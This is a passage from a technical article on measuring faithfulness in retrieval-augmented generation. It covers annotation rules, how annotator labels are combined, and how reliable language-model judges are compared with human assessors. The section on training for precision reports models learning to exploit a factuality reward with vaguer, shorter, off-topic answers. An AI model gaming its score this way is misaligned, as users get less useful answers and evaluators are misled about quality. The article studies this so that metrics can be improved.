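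High agreement also doesn't prove that a rule is good. If a protocol rejected every sentence that contains a pronoun, annotators would agree almost perfectly and be wrong much of the time. Thorne and colleagues therefore checked 227 claims themselves and found that about 91% had both the right label and adequate evidence. Four labels were wrong. More often, the label was right but the selected sentences weren't enough to support it, a problem they could find only because the annotators had recorded their evidence as well as their verdicts.

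### A combined set of rules

The following rules combine these guidelines with the earlier points about dates and numbers. No project has tested them as a set.

1. Fix the source before anyone starts labelling. List the passages with their titles and dates, decide whether the user's question counts, and let annotators combine passages.
2. Read the answer without the source and split it into claims. Keep every hedge, date and causal link. Set aside sentences that make no claim, and label a claim "unclear" if its meaning can't be worked out from the answer and the conversation.
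3. State the tolerance for dates, numbers and places. A claim may be vaguer or more cautious than the source. It may be more specific or more certain only within a written tolerance.
4. Allow only the inferences on a written list: rewording, working out whom a name or pronoun refers to, arithmetic, and combining facts from several passages. If a claim needs any other fact, write the fact down and give the claim a separate label.
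5. Quote the words that support or contradict the claim. If there are none, the claim is not supported.
6. Record doubt separately from the verdict. The annotator always chooses a verdict, then notes any other reasonable reading that would change it.

The idea of reading the answer before the source comes from Rashkin and colleagues. The instruction to keep causal links follows *AVeriTeC*, where annotators judge whether one event caused the other, not just whether both happened.

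Quoting takes time, but it makes a verdict easier to check and helps a reviewer see why two people disagreed. If they quoted different sentences, one of them may have missed something. Otherwise, they understood the same sentence differently or applied different rules.

Recording doubt separately from the verdict improves on both versions of MEMERAG's scheme. When "challenging to determine" is one of the verdicts, an annotator who chooses it doesn't reveal which way they were leaning. Without that option, a hesitant verdict looks the same as a confident one. Some evidence suggests that annotators' doubts are informative. In *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of hallucination detection, annotators agreed less often on claims they had expressed uncertainty about. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) found that individual annotators can recognise ambiguous sentences, and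 that ambiguity explains much of the variation in their labels.

### Four borderline claims

The first claim contains a date range: "Construction of the Forth Bridge lasted from 1882 to 1890." One passage states that construction began in 1882, and the other that the bridge opened on 4 March 1890. The annotator splits the claim into a start and an end, and can quote the first passage to support the start. Neither passage gives a finishing date for the end. The builders might have finished in 1889 and spent the winter testing the bridge. A tolerance of one year doesn't help, since there is no finishing date to compare with 1890. The end therefore needs an added assumption, that construction continued until the year of the opening. The annotator writes this down and gives the end the separate label. An evaluator who meets many claims like this could add the assumption to the list of permitted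 inferences.

Suppose a passage states that storms close a bridge every winter, and the answer is "Storms may close the bridge in winter." The hedge makes the claim weaker than the source. The sentence would fail under MEMERAG's prompt because it changes the level of certainty, but it passes under the combined rules because whatever happens every winter may happen in winter. The annotator can still note a doubt, since a reader might take "may" to mean that closures are rare. If the passage and the answer were swapped, the claim would be stronger than its source and would fail.

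The cooked onions example from *RAGTruth* tests the list of inferences. The annotator can quote "Stir in onions", but no inference on the list leads from that to cooked onions, so under the combined rules the onions are supported and the cooking is not. The rule about fixing the source also matters here. If an earlier step of the recipe says to fry the onions and the evaluator supplied only the last step, the evaluation is at fault, not the answer.

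The fourth claim comes from Rashkin and colleagues' data. A user asks what awards Ann Veneman has won, and the system answers that she received an award of distinction from a college of the University of California, Davis, in 2009. The retrieved text reports that "she" received it and later mentions "Veneman", but never gives a first name. Three of five annotators decided that the text didn't fully support the answer. The combined rules leave less room for disagreement, because the evaluator must decide in advance whether the page's title is part of the source. Thorne and colleagues allow annotators to use titles to identify who a passage is about. If the title is "Ann Veneman", the claim is supported. If the passage has no title, the claim is not supported, because the annotator can't establish from the source alone who "she" is. The annotator would then record a doubt, because the passage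 is very probably about the same person.

### What to do when annotators still disagree

Annotators will still disagree on some cases under any set of rules. An evaluator can then ask an expert to decide, take the majority label, or keep all the labels.

Asking an expert to decide makes most sense when an annotator has made a mistake. In *VeriTrail*, the majority label became the final one for 81% of 560 claims, and an author of the study decided the rest. Some of those remaining claims had no majority label, and for others the annotators had misapplied the instructions, missed evidence or needed documents they didn't have. A majority vote would have preserved the mistakes. Expert decisions can also improve the rules. Rashkin and colleagues collected the cases their annotators found difficult, ruled on them, and added the recurring patterns to the guidelines. But if a claim has two reasonable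 readings, the expert's label only records which one the expert prefers.

A majority vote is cheaper and removes most careless errors. Suppose a share $p$ of all qualified annotators would call a claim supported, and the evaluator picks five of them at random. The probability that at least three choose "supported" is

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

If $p$ is 0.9, the majority chooses "supported" about 99% of the time. If $p$ is 0.6, it does so only 68% of the time, so five other annotators would produce the opposite label in nearly a third of cases. The final label doesn't show how close the vote was. Under a majority vote, the answer about Ann Veneman, which three of five annotators rejected, gets the same label as one that all five rejected.

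Every annotator's label is worth keeping because the way annotators disagree is informative. *AmbiFC* (2021), a fact-checking dataset, has two labels for every section of a Wikipedia page and five for each section in which an annotator found evidence for or against the claim. Annotators disagreed between "supported" and "neutral" on 20,366 sections, but between "supported" and "refuted" on only 6,248. They therefore disagreed more often about whether the evidence was sufficient than about which side it favoured. MEMERAG's extended set also has five labels per sentence. Cruz Blandón and colleagues suggest comparing the distribution of these labels with a language model's verdicts when it judges the same sentence repeatedly.

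The choice can change a system's score considerably. If $p_i$ is now the share of annotators who called claim $i$ supported, the scores for $n$ claims are

$$F_{\text{majority}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[p_i > \tfrac{1}{2}\right] \qquad\qquad F_{\text{distribution}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Suppose an answer has ten claims. All five annotators accept six of them, and three of the five accept each of the other four. Scoring each claim by majority vote gives the answer a score of 1, while averaging the share of annotators who accept each claim gives 0.84. A strict expert who rejected all four disputed claims would give 0.6.

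Five labels give only a rough estimate of the share of annotators who would accept a single claim. If the true share is 60%, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.22. The estimate is much better when averaged over hundreds of claims. A larger problem is that a vote of four to one can come from a careless annotator or an ambiguous sentence, and the share is the same in both cases.

The separate record of doubt helps explain why annotators disagree. If nobody noted a doubt, somebody has probably overlooked something, and an expert can check the quotations. If several annotators noted the same alternative reading, the evaluator should keep the full distribution of labels, because another vote wouldn't make the sentence any clearer. Seo and colleagues likewise treated mislabelled pairs differently from ambiguous ones. An evaluator who can't afford expert review can use the majority label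 for disputes without a recorded doubt and report how many there were.

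## Do faithfulness scores reward vague answers?

The combined rules allow a claim to be vaguer than its source but not more specific. That is right for a test of support, but it means a system can raise its score by giving less detail. If a source $D$ supports a claim $c$, and $c$ entails a vaguer claim $c'$, then $D$ supports $c'$ too:

$$D \models c \ \text{ and } \ c \models c' \quad\Rightarrow\quad D \models c'$$

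Making a claim vaguer can therefore turn a failure into a pass, but not the reverse. Suppose a model has to find the Forth Bridge's opening date in a long document full of dates. The invented figures below show how often it would be right at three levels of detail, and how often ten such independent claims would all be right.

| Claim | One claim is supported | All ten are supported |
|---|---|---|
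| The bridge opened on 4 March 1890. | 80% | 11% |
| It opened in 1890. | 93% | 48% |
| It opened in the nineteenth century. | 99% | 90% |

Leaving out detail sometimes improves an answer. The earlier five-claim answer about the bridge had a faithfulness score of 0.6, because the passages didn't support "late 1882" or the designer's name. If the model writes "1882" and drops the designer, the score rises to 1, and the answer loses only details that the passages didn't support. But "The Forth Bridge is a railway bridge that opened in the nineteenth century" also scores 1, although it leaves out most of what the passages contain.

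### Training a model on precision

Training a model to maximise such a score directly rewards exploiting it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several rewards. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and looked for evidence on the web, so precision here is the share of claims supported by the web rather than by a set of retrieved passages. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

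| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report that a model rewarded only for factuality learns to write much shorter, less detailed answers. The table shows this less clearly. The model trained on precision alone made fewer claims than the original (about 40 instead of 46), but more of them were supported. One reason may be the reward formula, $F/(T+1)$, where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total. The added 1 avoids division by zero, but it also penalises very short answers, so a single correct claim earns 0.5 while 50 correct claims earn 0.98.

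The answers also drifted off the subject. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding the number of supported claims worsened this problem, because general statements are easy to get right and each one adds to the reward. Rewarding relevance helped, but slightly lowered precision.

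### SCORE's specificity formula

Shomee and colleagues designed SCORE partly because existing metrics can overrate generic answers. For each claim in an answer, three automatic judges label the hazard, location, timeline and intensity "yes" (supported), "no" (unsupported) or "n/a" (not mentioned), and the majority decides. For each kind of detail $d$, let $\bar{s}_d$ be the share of "yes" among the claims labelled "yes" or "no". The specificity score is then

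$$\text{Specificity} = \frac{\sum_{d \in M} \alpha_d\, \bar{s}_d}{\sum_{d \in M} \alpha_d}$$

where $M$ contains the kinds of detail that at least one claim mentions. The weights $\alpha_d$ are 0.6 for hazard, 0.2 for location, and 0.1 each for timeline and intensity.

If an answer has one claim, whose hazard and location are supported and whose intensity is not mentioned, its score depends on the timeline label.

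| Timeline | Calculation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 0.9 | 1.0 |
| No | (0.6 + 0.2) / 0.9 | 0.89 |
| N/A | (0.6 + 0.2) / 0.8 | 1.0 |

A model that leaves out the timeline gets the same score as one that gives a supported timeline, and the same is true of the location. For example, "Ice storms can damage buildings" scores 0.6/0.6, or 1.0, if a passage supports the hazard, and adding an unsupported location would lower the score to 0.75. The formula therefore measures whether the details in an answer are supported, not how many there are, so it is in effect another faithfulness score, restricted to four kinds of detail.

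Shomee and colleagues exclude missing details so that answers aren't marked down for omitting rarely mentioned ones, such as intensity. That is reasonable if the passages don't give an intensity. An evaluator who wants to discourage omissions could instead always divide by the full weight of 1 and count a supported detail as 1, a missing one as 0 and an unsupported one as −1. The three answers in the table would then score 0.9 (supported timeline), 0.7 (unsupported) and 0.8 (missing). If unsupported details also counted as 0, guessing could never lower a model's score. With the penalty, a guess raises the score on average only if it is more likely than not to be supported.

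Another of SCORE's tests is a better indicator of vagueness. Shomee and colleagues changed the hazard or location in each question and compared the new answer with the old one. Gemini 2.5's answers changed less than GPT-4o's, probably because they were generic enough to fit almost any place. Yet a separate model that rated how well each answer suited its question gave Gemini's answers the higher score, 7.08 to 6.69. Relevance scores can therefore miss vagueness too.

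### Vague and hedged errors

Some protocols deliberately don't count vague mistakes as hallucinations. Valjakka and colleagues include the rule "Wrong-but-vague is NOT a hallucination" in their prompts for judging factual correctness. Their criterion counts only contradictions and specific false details, so a vague wrong answer is classed as merely incorrect. Their human annotators follow the same principle. For example, "I am not sure" is not a hallucination when the question asks for the capital of France.

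Under the annotation rules in *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a shared task on Arabic question answering, a fabricated claim presented as fact is a hallucination, but a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty is only an error. Two annotators agreed closely when applying these rules, with a kappa of at least 0.94 for each of 17 models.

The two rules classify "I think it's Lyon" differently. The decision tree in Valjakka and colleagues' prompt checks whether an answer conflicts with the reference before checking whether it expresses uncertainty, so this answer counts as a hallucination. In the shared task, it would count as an error. The stricter treatment suits RAG better, because a model given a passage naming Paris has no good reason to suggest Lyon, even tentatively.

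Readers are less likely to act on these errors than on confident inventions, which is a good reason to separate the two. But under either rule, a model that answers "I am not sure" to every question has a hallucination rate of zero. Any report of a hallucination rate therefore has to include the share of questions the model answered correctly.

### Checking coverage as well as support

The most direct remedy is to list the facts that a good answer should contain and measure how many of them appear. This share is called coverage or recall. It doesn't work alone, because a model can raise it by writing down everything that might be on the list. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) points out that an answer can earn a high reward for coverage while containing a lot of poor material. Its method also measures precision, which it defines as the share of the answer's statements that are both correct and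 necessary, and combines the two in a weighted harmonic mean. With equal weights, for precision $P$ and recall $R$, this is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a good answer about the Forth Bridge needs four facts, and answers are scored by the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An answer that gives one of the facts and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so it scores 0.4. An answer that gives all four plus six useless or false statements has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.57. An answer with three of the facts and one false statement scores 0.75. The harmonic mean is low when either figure is low, so an answer scores poorly if it says very little or tries to say everything.

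Someone has to write the list, though, and if its requirements are vague, vague answers will satisfy them. For example, "in the nineteenth century" satisfies the requirement "states when the bridge opened". The list can also include facts that the search didn't find, which encourages the model to guess. RAGChecker's measure of context utilisation avoids the second problem by counting only the reference facts that the retrieved passages support.

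### Scoring answers at several levels of detail

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, give each question a series of correct answers, from the most to the least specific, and call this GRANOLA. In one example, ChatGPT's answers for Mark Bils's birth date included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958, so all three dates are wrong, but all three have the correct year.

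An answer is accurate if it matches any level. Its informativeness is $e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$, where $i$ is the level it matches and $\lambda$ sets how quickly it falls as $i$ increases. An answer that matches no level gets 0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores for Bils are as follows.

| Answer | Level | Accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 1958 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| December 1958 | 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
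| 1958 | 3 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 22 March 1958 | None | 0 | 0 |

Yona and colleagues built 12,452 such questions by giving a language model short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They checked 358 of the answers by hand and found all of them correct, though some were trivial or in the wrong order.

They also tested DRAG, a method for producing answers at the right level of detail. The model answers the same question several times, and a second step writes down what the answers have in common, which for Bils would be "1958". With ordinary answers, accepting coarser levels raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models nearly always gave full detail even when wrong. With DRAG, it raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. For one model, DRAG reduced wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%. Telling the model to admit when it didn't know had a similar effect, but left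 about 20% of the questions unanswered, compared with 7% for DRAG.

These tests involved no retrieval. Yona and colleagues also warn that coarse answers are easier to guess. A model might guess from a Russian-sounding name that someone was born in Russia, without knowing anything else about them. In RAG, checking the answer against a passage doesn't show whether the model guessed, because a correct guess agrees with the passage too.

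The levels are also unevenly spaced. Going from a day to a month loses a different amount of information from going from a city to a country, but the formula treats each step alike. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the possibilities. If $E$ is the set of all people and $E_c$ is the set of people for whom claim $c$ would be true, then

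$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |E_c|}{\log |E|}$$

Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so an answer that says England instead of London keeps about 70% of the information. The measure depends on how rare a property is, not how useful it is to know. If birthdays are evenly spread, "born on 29 February" applies to one person in 1,461 and scores 0.45, more than "born in London".

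### Backing off until a claim is reliable

Several methods reduce detail on purpose, but only where the model is likely to be wrong. The earliest, from *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), gives each claim a confidence score and deletes claims that score below a threshold. It sets the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that relies on examples with known answers. For each example, the method finds the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are correct. It then chooses a threshold high enough for, say, 95% of the examples. If new questions resemble the examples, at least 95% of the filtered answers should contain no errors.

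An empty answer also contains no errors. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied this kind of filter to systems that search several times before answering, using two models and three sets of 60 questions. Without the filter, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported. With the filter set to a target of 95%, 95.8% to 97.2% were. But the filter kept 4% to 31% of the claims, and only 10% to 51% of the answers had any claims left.

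The answers left after filtering may not have been much more reliable than the unfiltered ones. In the worst of the six combinations, 9.7% of answers were non-empty. At least 2.8% of all answers still contained an unsupported claim, and an empty answer can't contain one, so at least 29% of the non-empty answers did. Before filtering, the rate was between 24% and 44%. In that combination, most of the apparent gain came from deleting whole answers.

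*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports three further figures: the share of answers that are non-empty, the share of non-empty answers that are free of errors, and the share of all answers that still contain enough correct information to answer the question. The paper also found that the guarantee failed when the new questions differed from the examples or when someone had added distracting material.

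Replacing a doubtful claim with a vaguer one loses less information than deleting it. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard wrongly said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Goren and colleagues point out that "has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been both true and informative. In their method, the model assigns a confidence score to each claim and writes a series of vaguer versions of the doubtful ones, with deletion as the last option. It keeps the most specific version whose confidence exceeds a threshold. Across five models, the error rate, averaged over all levels of retained information, was 21% lower than with deletion on one benchmark and 13% lower on another. People and automatic judges generally preferred the revised answers to the originals, though the strength of that preference varied by model.

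A very high confidence threshold can leave a claim with almost no information. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) trained a model to rewrite claims for a chosen level of confidence. At the lowest level, it kept Miguel Díaz's full birth date, 8 May 1994, and at a middle level it gave only the year. At a high level, it wrote that he was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is uninformative and hard to check. The same model left the founding date of the United States unchanged at all three levels, so it didn't make every claim vague.

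Both methods rely on the model's confidence, which can be high even when the model is wrong. A RAG system also has the retrieved passages, so it could write the same series of versions and keep the most specific one that a passage supports.

### When the source is vague

If a passage says only that a bridge opened in the 1890s, "the 1890s" is the best possible answer. A fixed scale like GRANOLA's would give that answer a lower score because it isn't a full date. In RAG, the top level of the scale should be the most specific answer the passages support.

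| Source | Answer | Supported? | Detail left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened on 4 March 1890. | It opened in 1890. | Yes | Day and month |
| The bridge opened in the 1890s. | It opened in the 1890s. | Yes | None |
| The bridge opened in the 1890s. | It opened in 1890. | No | None |
| One passage gives 1889 and another 1890. | Sources date the opening to 1889 or 1890. | Yes | None |

The question matters too. Someone who asks in which century the bridge opened doesn't need the day, so "the nineteenth" is a complete answer.

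SCORE is right to ignore a missing timeline when the passages don't contain one. In the Richland example, no passage gave dates for when ice storms would get worse, so penalising the answer for omitting them would have encouraged the model to invent some. If a passage had contained a dated forecast, leaving out the date would have been a loss to the specialist. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the passages contain a detail before penalising an answer for omitting it.

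## Can language models judge support reliably?

Checking answers by hand is slow. The English annotators for MEMERAG, a benchmark by Cruz Blandón and colleagues, needed about five and a half minutes per question. Most faithfulness scores therefore come from automatic judges. Researchers test those judges by comparing their verdicts with people's, so the tests are only as reliable as the human verdicts.

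### Entailment models, small checkers and large models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. An evaluator supplies the source as the first text and the claim as the second, and accepts the claim if the probability of entailment exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. These models are small and fast, but they don't take instructions, so an evaluator can't tell one to allow rounding or to count the user's question as part of the source.

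Valjakka and colleagues used an entailment model to check whether short reference answers entailed full answers. It flagged 468 of the 499 answers that their annotator had judged free of hallucinations. Neither text included the question, and "Paris" alone doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris". Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raised the average kappa with the annotator from 0.04 to 0.33, but the researchers chose that threshold using the annotator's labels.

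A small trained checker is a language model trained further for this one task. MiniCheck 7B, for example, is a general model with 7 billion parameters that was trained further on 14,000 entailment examples from ANLI, a dataset designed to be hard for models, and 21,000 examples written by a much larger model. Such a checker takes little enough compute to score every answer during the training of another model.

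The third option is to give a large general model the source, the claim and a prompt that explains the task. Such a model is the slowest and most expensive kind of judge, but it can follow written rules and explain its verdicts. Seo and colleagues compared large general models with trained checkers on their cleaned benchmark, CLEARFACTS. The table gives macro F1 for three groups of examples: AggreFact, which combines 11 older datasets; HoVer, whose claims take several Wikipedia articles to check; and CoverBench, which has complex material such as financial tables.

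| Judge | AggreFact | HoVer | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, with examples in the prompt | 85.4 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with examples in the prompt | 81.0 | 79.0 | 71.3 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 82.0 | 74.9 | 59.3 |
| ClearCheck 8B | 81.1 | 81.0 | 66.0 |

MiniCheck scores nearly as high as o1 on AggreFact, but far below it when the judge has to combine several facts. Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck to reduce this gap. They had a language model take a fact from one Wikipedia article, ask a question about it, and answer the question from another article. Repeating this produced chains of facts, which the model turned into claims that needed several documents to check. To make unsupported claims, they removed some of the documents or changed a detail. Adding 25,200 of these examples to the training data raised the score on CoverBench from 58.5 to 66.0 and on HoVer from 75.6 to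 81.0. The weakness therefore comes partly from the training data, not only from the model's size.

### GPT-4o and the TREC assessors

The largest direct comparison of a model with people comes from the TREC 2024 RAG track, where Thakur and colleagues evaluated 45 submissions on 36 topics. For each judgment, they gave GPT-4o a sentence and the first passage cited in that sentence. In the prompt, they suggested a version of the "according to" test and asked GPT-4o to label the support as full, partial or none, without an explanation. Assessors trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs TREC, judged the same pairs.

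The assessors labelled 6,742 pairs from scratch on 22 topics. On the other 14 topics, they saw GPT-4o's label for each of 4,165 pairs and could keep or change it.

| Labels | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors, from scratch | 41% | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| Assessors who saw GPT-4o's label | 44% | 26% | 31% |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 49% | 32% | 19% |

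GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same label for 56% of pairs when the assessors worked from scratch, and for 72% when the assessors saw GPT-4o's label. Given how often each side used each label, chance would produce agreement of about 34% and 35%, so kappa is roughly 0.33 and 0.57. Most of the disagreements involved partial support.

GPT-4o also gave higher scores than the assessors did. For the pairs labelled from scratch, the average score is 0.64 by GPT-4o's labels and 0.53 by the assessors', with partial support given half credit. A system's absolute score therefore depends heavily on who judged it.

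The ranking of systems depends on it much less. Thakur and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of systems. If two judges put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Tau was above 0.79 for both precision and recall, so GPT-4o and the assessors ordered about nine in ten pairs of systems the same way. Overrating every system by a similar amount doesn't change their order, and random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of sentences. GPT-4o's scores for one system on one topic, which rest on far fewer sentences, differed widely from the assessors' scores. These results support using GPT-4o to compare systems, but not to decide whether a particular sentence is safe to rely on.

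### Anchoring on the model's label

The rise from 56% to 72% could be due to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The table uses Thakur and colleagues' figures to show where the rise happened. For each label GPT-4o gave, it shows how often the assessors chose the same one.

| GPT-4o's label | Assessors agreed, from scratch | Assessors agreed, having seen the label |
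|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

When assessors saw GPT-4o's label, agreement rose most for partial support, where the right label is least clear and a suggestion should have the most influence. But the largest disagreements, where GPT-4o chose full support and the assessor chose no support, didn't become less common. They made up 5.9% of pairs labelled from scratch and 6.3% of pairs where the assessor saw GPT-4o's label. Assessors seem to have accepted GPT-4o's suggestion when they were unsure and rejected it when they thought it was clearly wrong.

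This pattern fits anchoring, but it has two other possible explanations. The two groups of pairs came from different topics, and the second group may have been easier. A suggested label can also make assessors more accurate, for example by prompting them to look again for evidence they had missed. To separate these effects, researchers would need to have people label the same pairs with and without suggestions, including some deliberately wrong ones. Until someone does this, labels that people have edited from a model's output are poor evidence of the model's accuracy, because the model helped produce them.

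### The third opinion

Thakur and colleagues then took 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed, about 15 per topic, and asked another person to label them from scratch.

| | Assessor had worked from scratch | Assessor had seen GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Third person matched GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| Third person matched the assessor | 31% | 37% |
| Third person matched neither | 18% | 11% |
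| Kappa with GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Kappa with the assessor | −0.03 | 0.07 |

The very low kappas aren't comparable with those from ordinary agreement studies, because the sample leaves out every pair on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed. We can make a rough estimate for the whole set by assuming that the third person would have accepted every label GPT-4o and the assessor shared. GPT-4o would then match the third person on about 78% of the pairs labelled from scratch, and the assessors would match on about 70%. Both figures are upper limits, since the third person might have rejected some of the shared labels.

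Thakur and colleagues conclude that language models can be a reliable alternative to people for this task. The re-check is stronger evidence that the assessors' labels were unreliable. Assessors sometimes chose "no support" when the passage stated the claim directly, in the middle or at the end. For example, an assessor found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, though the passage gives both ages. Assessors also occasionally chose "full support" for a claim the passage didn't mention, perhaps because they knew about the subject. A judge that read every passage perfectly would have disagreed with these labels, so 56% understates GPT-4o's accuracy. The annotators of the ice storm forecast also misapplied their own guideline when they accepted a time range that no passage contained.

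GPT-4o made mistakes of its own. It confused similar terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", and sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence and judged it fully supported. It also judged sentences partially supported when the passage was merely on the same theme. One of the errors that Thakur and colleagues attribute to it is debatable. The sentence says that "some partners" reportedly took advantage of Swift's naivety, and the passage reports this only of John Mayer. They consider the sentence fully supported, but GPT-4o's verdict of partial support seems fairer, because "some partners" implies more than one.

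The third opinion came from one person, who chose full support for half of the disputed pairs, while GPT-4o chose partial support for about half. Another person might have agreed with the assessors more often. Llama 3.1 405B labelled the same pairs with the same prompt. On the pairs that assessors had labelled from scratch, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. Both models tend to choose partial support, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right, and a second model can't replace the opinions of more people.

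This also limits what an evaluator can gain by combining several models. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) tested a jury of language models against ten single models, and the jury did no better than the best single model at judging whether text was grounded in its source. For the 2025 RAG track, Upadhyay and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, but kept the human assessors as a separate set of judges.

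### Giving the judge the annotators' rules

A model's judgments can differ from people's because its prompt leaves out the rules they followed. Cruz Blandón and colleagues tested this by giving four models different prompts. With the basic prompt, the models only had to decide whether the passages supported a sentence. Another prompt added the eight grounds for rejection from the annotation guideline. They also tried each prompt with an instruction to reason before answering.

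They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported sentences that the judge accepts and the share of unsupported sentences that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%. The table gives averages over the five languages.

| Judge | Basic | Basic, with reasoning | Guideline | Guideline, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.7 | 61.4 | 71.6 | 71.7 |
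| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66.7 | 68.8 | 72.6 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 58.0 | 59.9 | 62.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55.4 | 62.5 | 57.9 | 61.6 |

The guideline raised GPT-4o mini's score by about 12 points, far more than reasoning did. For the smallest model, reasoning helped more than the guideline, perhaps because that model had trouble applying eight rules at once.

Cruz Blandón and colleagues also counted each judge's errors on the English sentences, which shows what the guideline changed. Apart from the sentences that were "challenging to determine", people judged 261 (67%) supported and 126 unsupported.

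| Prompt for GPT-4o mini | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences rejected | Share of all sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 93% | 26% | 87% |
| Guideline | 83% | 57% | 70% |
| Guideline, with reasoning | 90% | 47% | 78% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4o mini accepted most sentences, including 93 of the 126 unsupported ones. With the guideline, it accepted only 54 unsupported sentences but wrongly rejected 45 supported ones, up from 17, so total errors fell only from 110 to 99. Balanced accuracy rose by much more because it gives the supported and unsupported groups equal weight, although the supported group is twice as large.

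The last column matters to anyone who uses the judge to score a system. With the basic prompt, the estimated faithfulness of these answers is 87%, which is 20 points too high. With the guideline, the estimate is 70%, close to the human figure, but mainly because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The errors might not cancel out on answers from a better or worse system.

Small changes of meaning were the hardest to detect. In French, GPT-4o mini caught only 8 of 30 shifts in nuance (27%), even with the guideline and reasoning. It did better with new information (68% of 81 cases) and contradictions (66% of 32). The guideline already rules out any change in certainty, specificity or nuance, so a missing rule doesn't explain the low figure. Llama 3.2 90B caught 5 of the 30. Most of these sentences had a single annotator, and annotators often disagreed about the reason for a rejection,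 so some of the 30 may not be real shifts. Even so, a judge like this will miss most answers that change "may help" to "will help".

Rehman and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared their version of RAGAS with two annotators. Its overall results were close to the annotators', but it was worse at identifying the unsupported statements. When most claims are supported, a judge can be accurate on average and still miss many of the unsupported ones.

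### Worked examples

Adding worked examples to the prompt can also improve a judge's verdicts. Seo and colleagues wrote nine examples, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory", each with the reasoning behind the verdict. The examples raised the scores of 11 of 12 general models on CLEARFACTS. o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result in the study, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 78.1 to 84.8. The exception, Qwen 2.5 32B, stayed at 81.2.

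Seo and colleagues suspect that examples help because a short instruction can't cover all the unusual cases. They took the examples from other datasets, so the models didn't see test questions in advance, and different sets of examples gave similar results. But the test leaves out ambiguous pairs, so it doesn't show whether examples help with the borderline cases that people find hard. An evaluator's obvious next step is to write examples that illustrate the protocol's own rules, such as one claim just inside a tolerance for dates and one just outside it.

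### Faithfulness and factual correctness as instructions

Valjakka and colleagues tested models newer than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 (both from 2026), but not on RAG answers. Three small models each answered the same 300 questions, drawn from three collections, and a human annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness.

Seven language models judged the same answers using two main prompts, one about faithfulness to the reference and one about factual correctness. The table shows each judge's agreement with the annotator (kappa), averaged over the three models that wrote the answers.

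| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Factual correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.33 |

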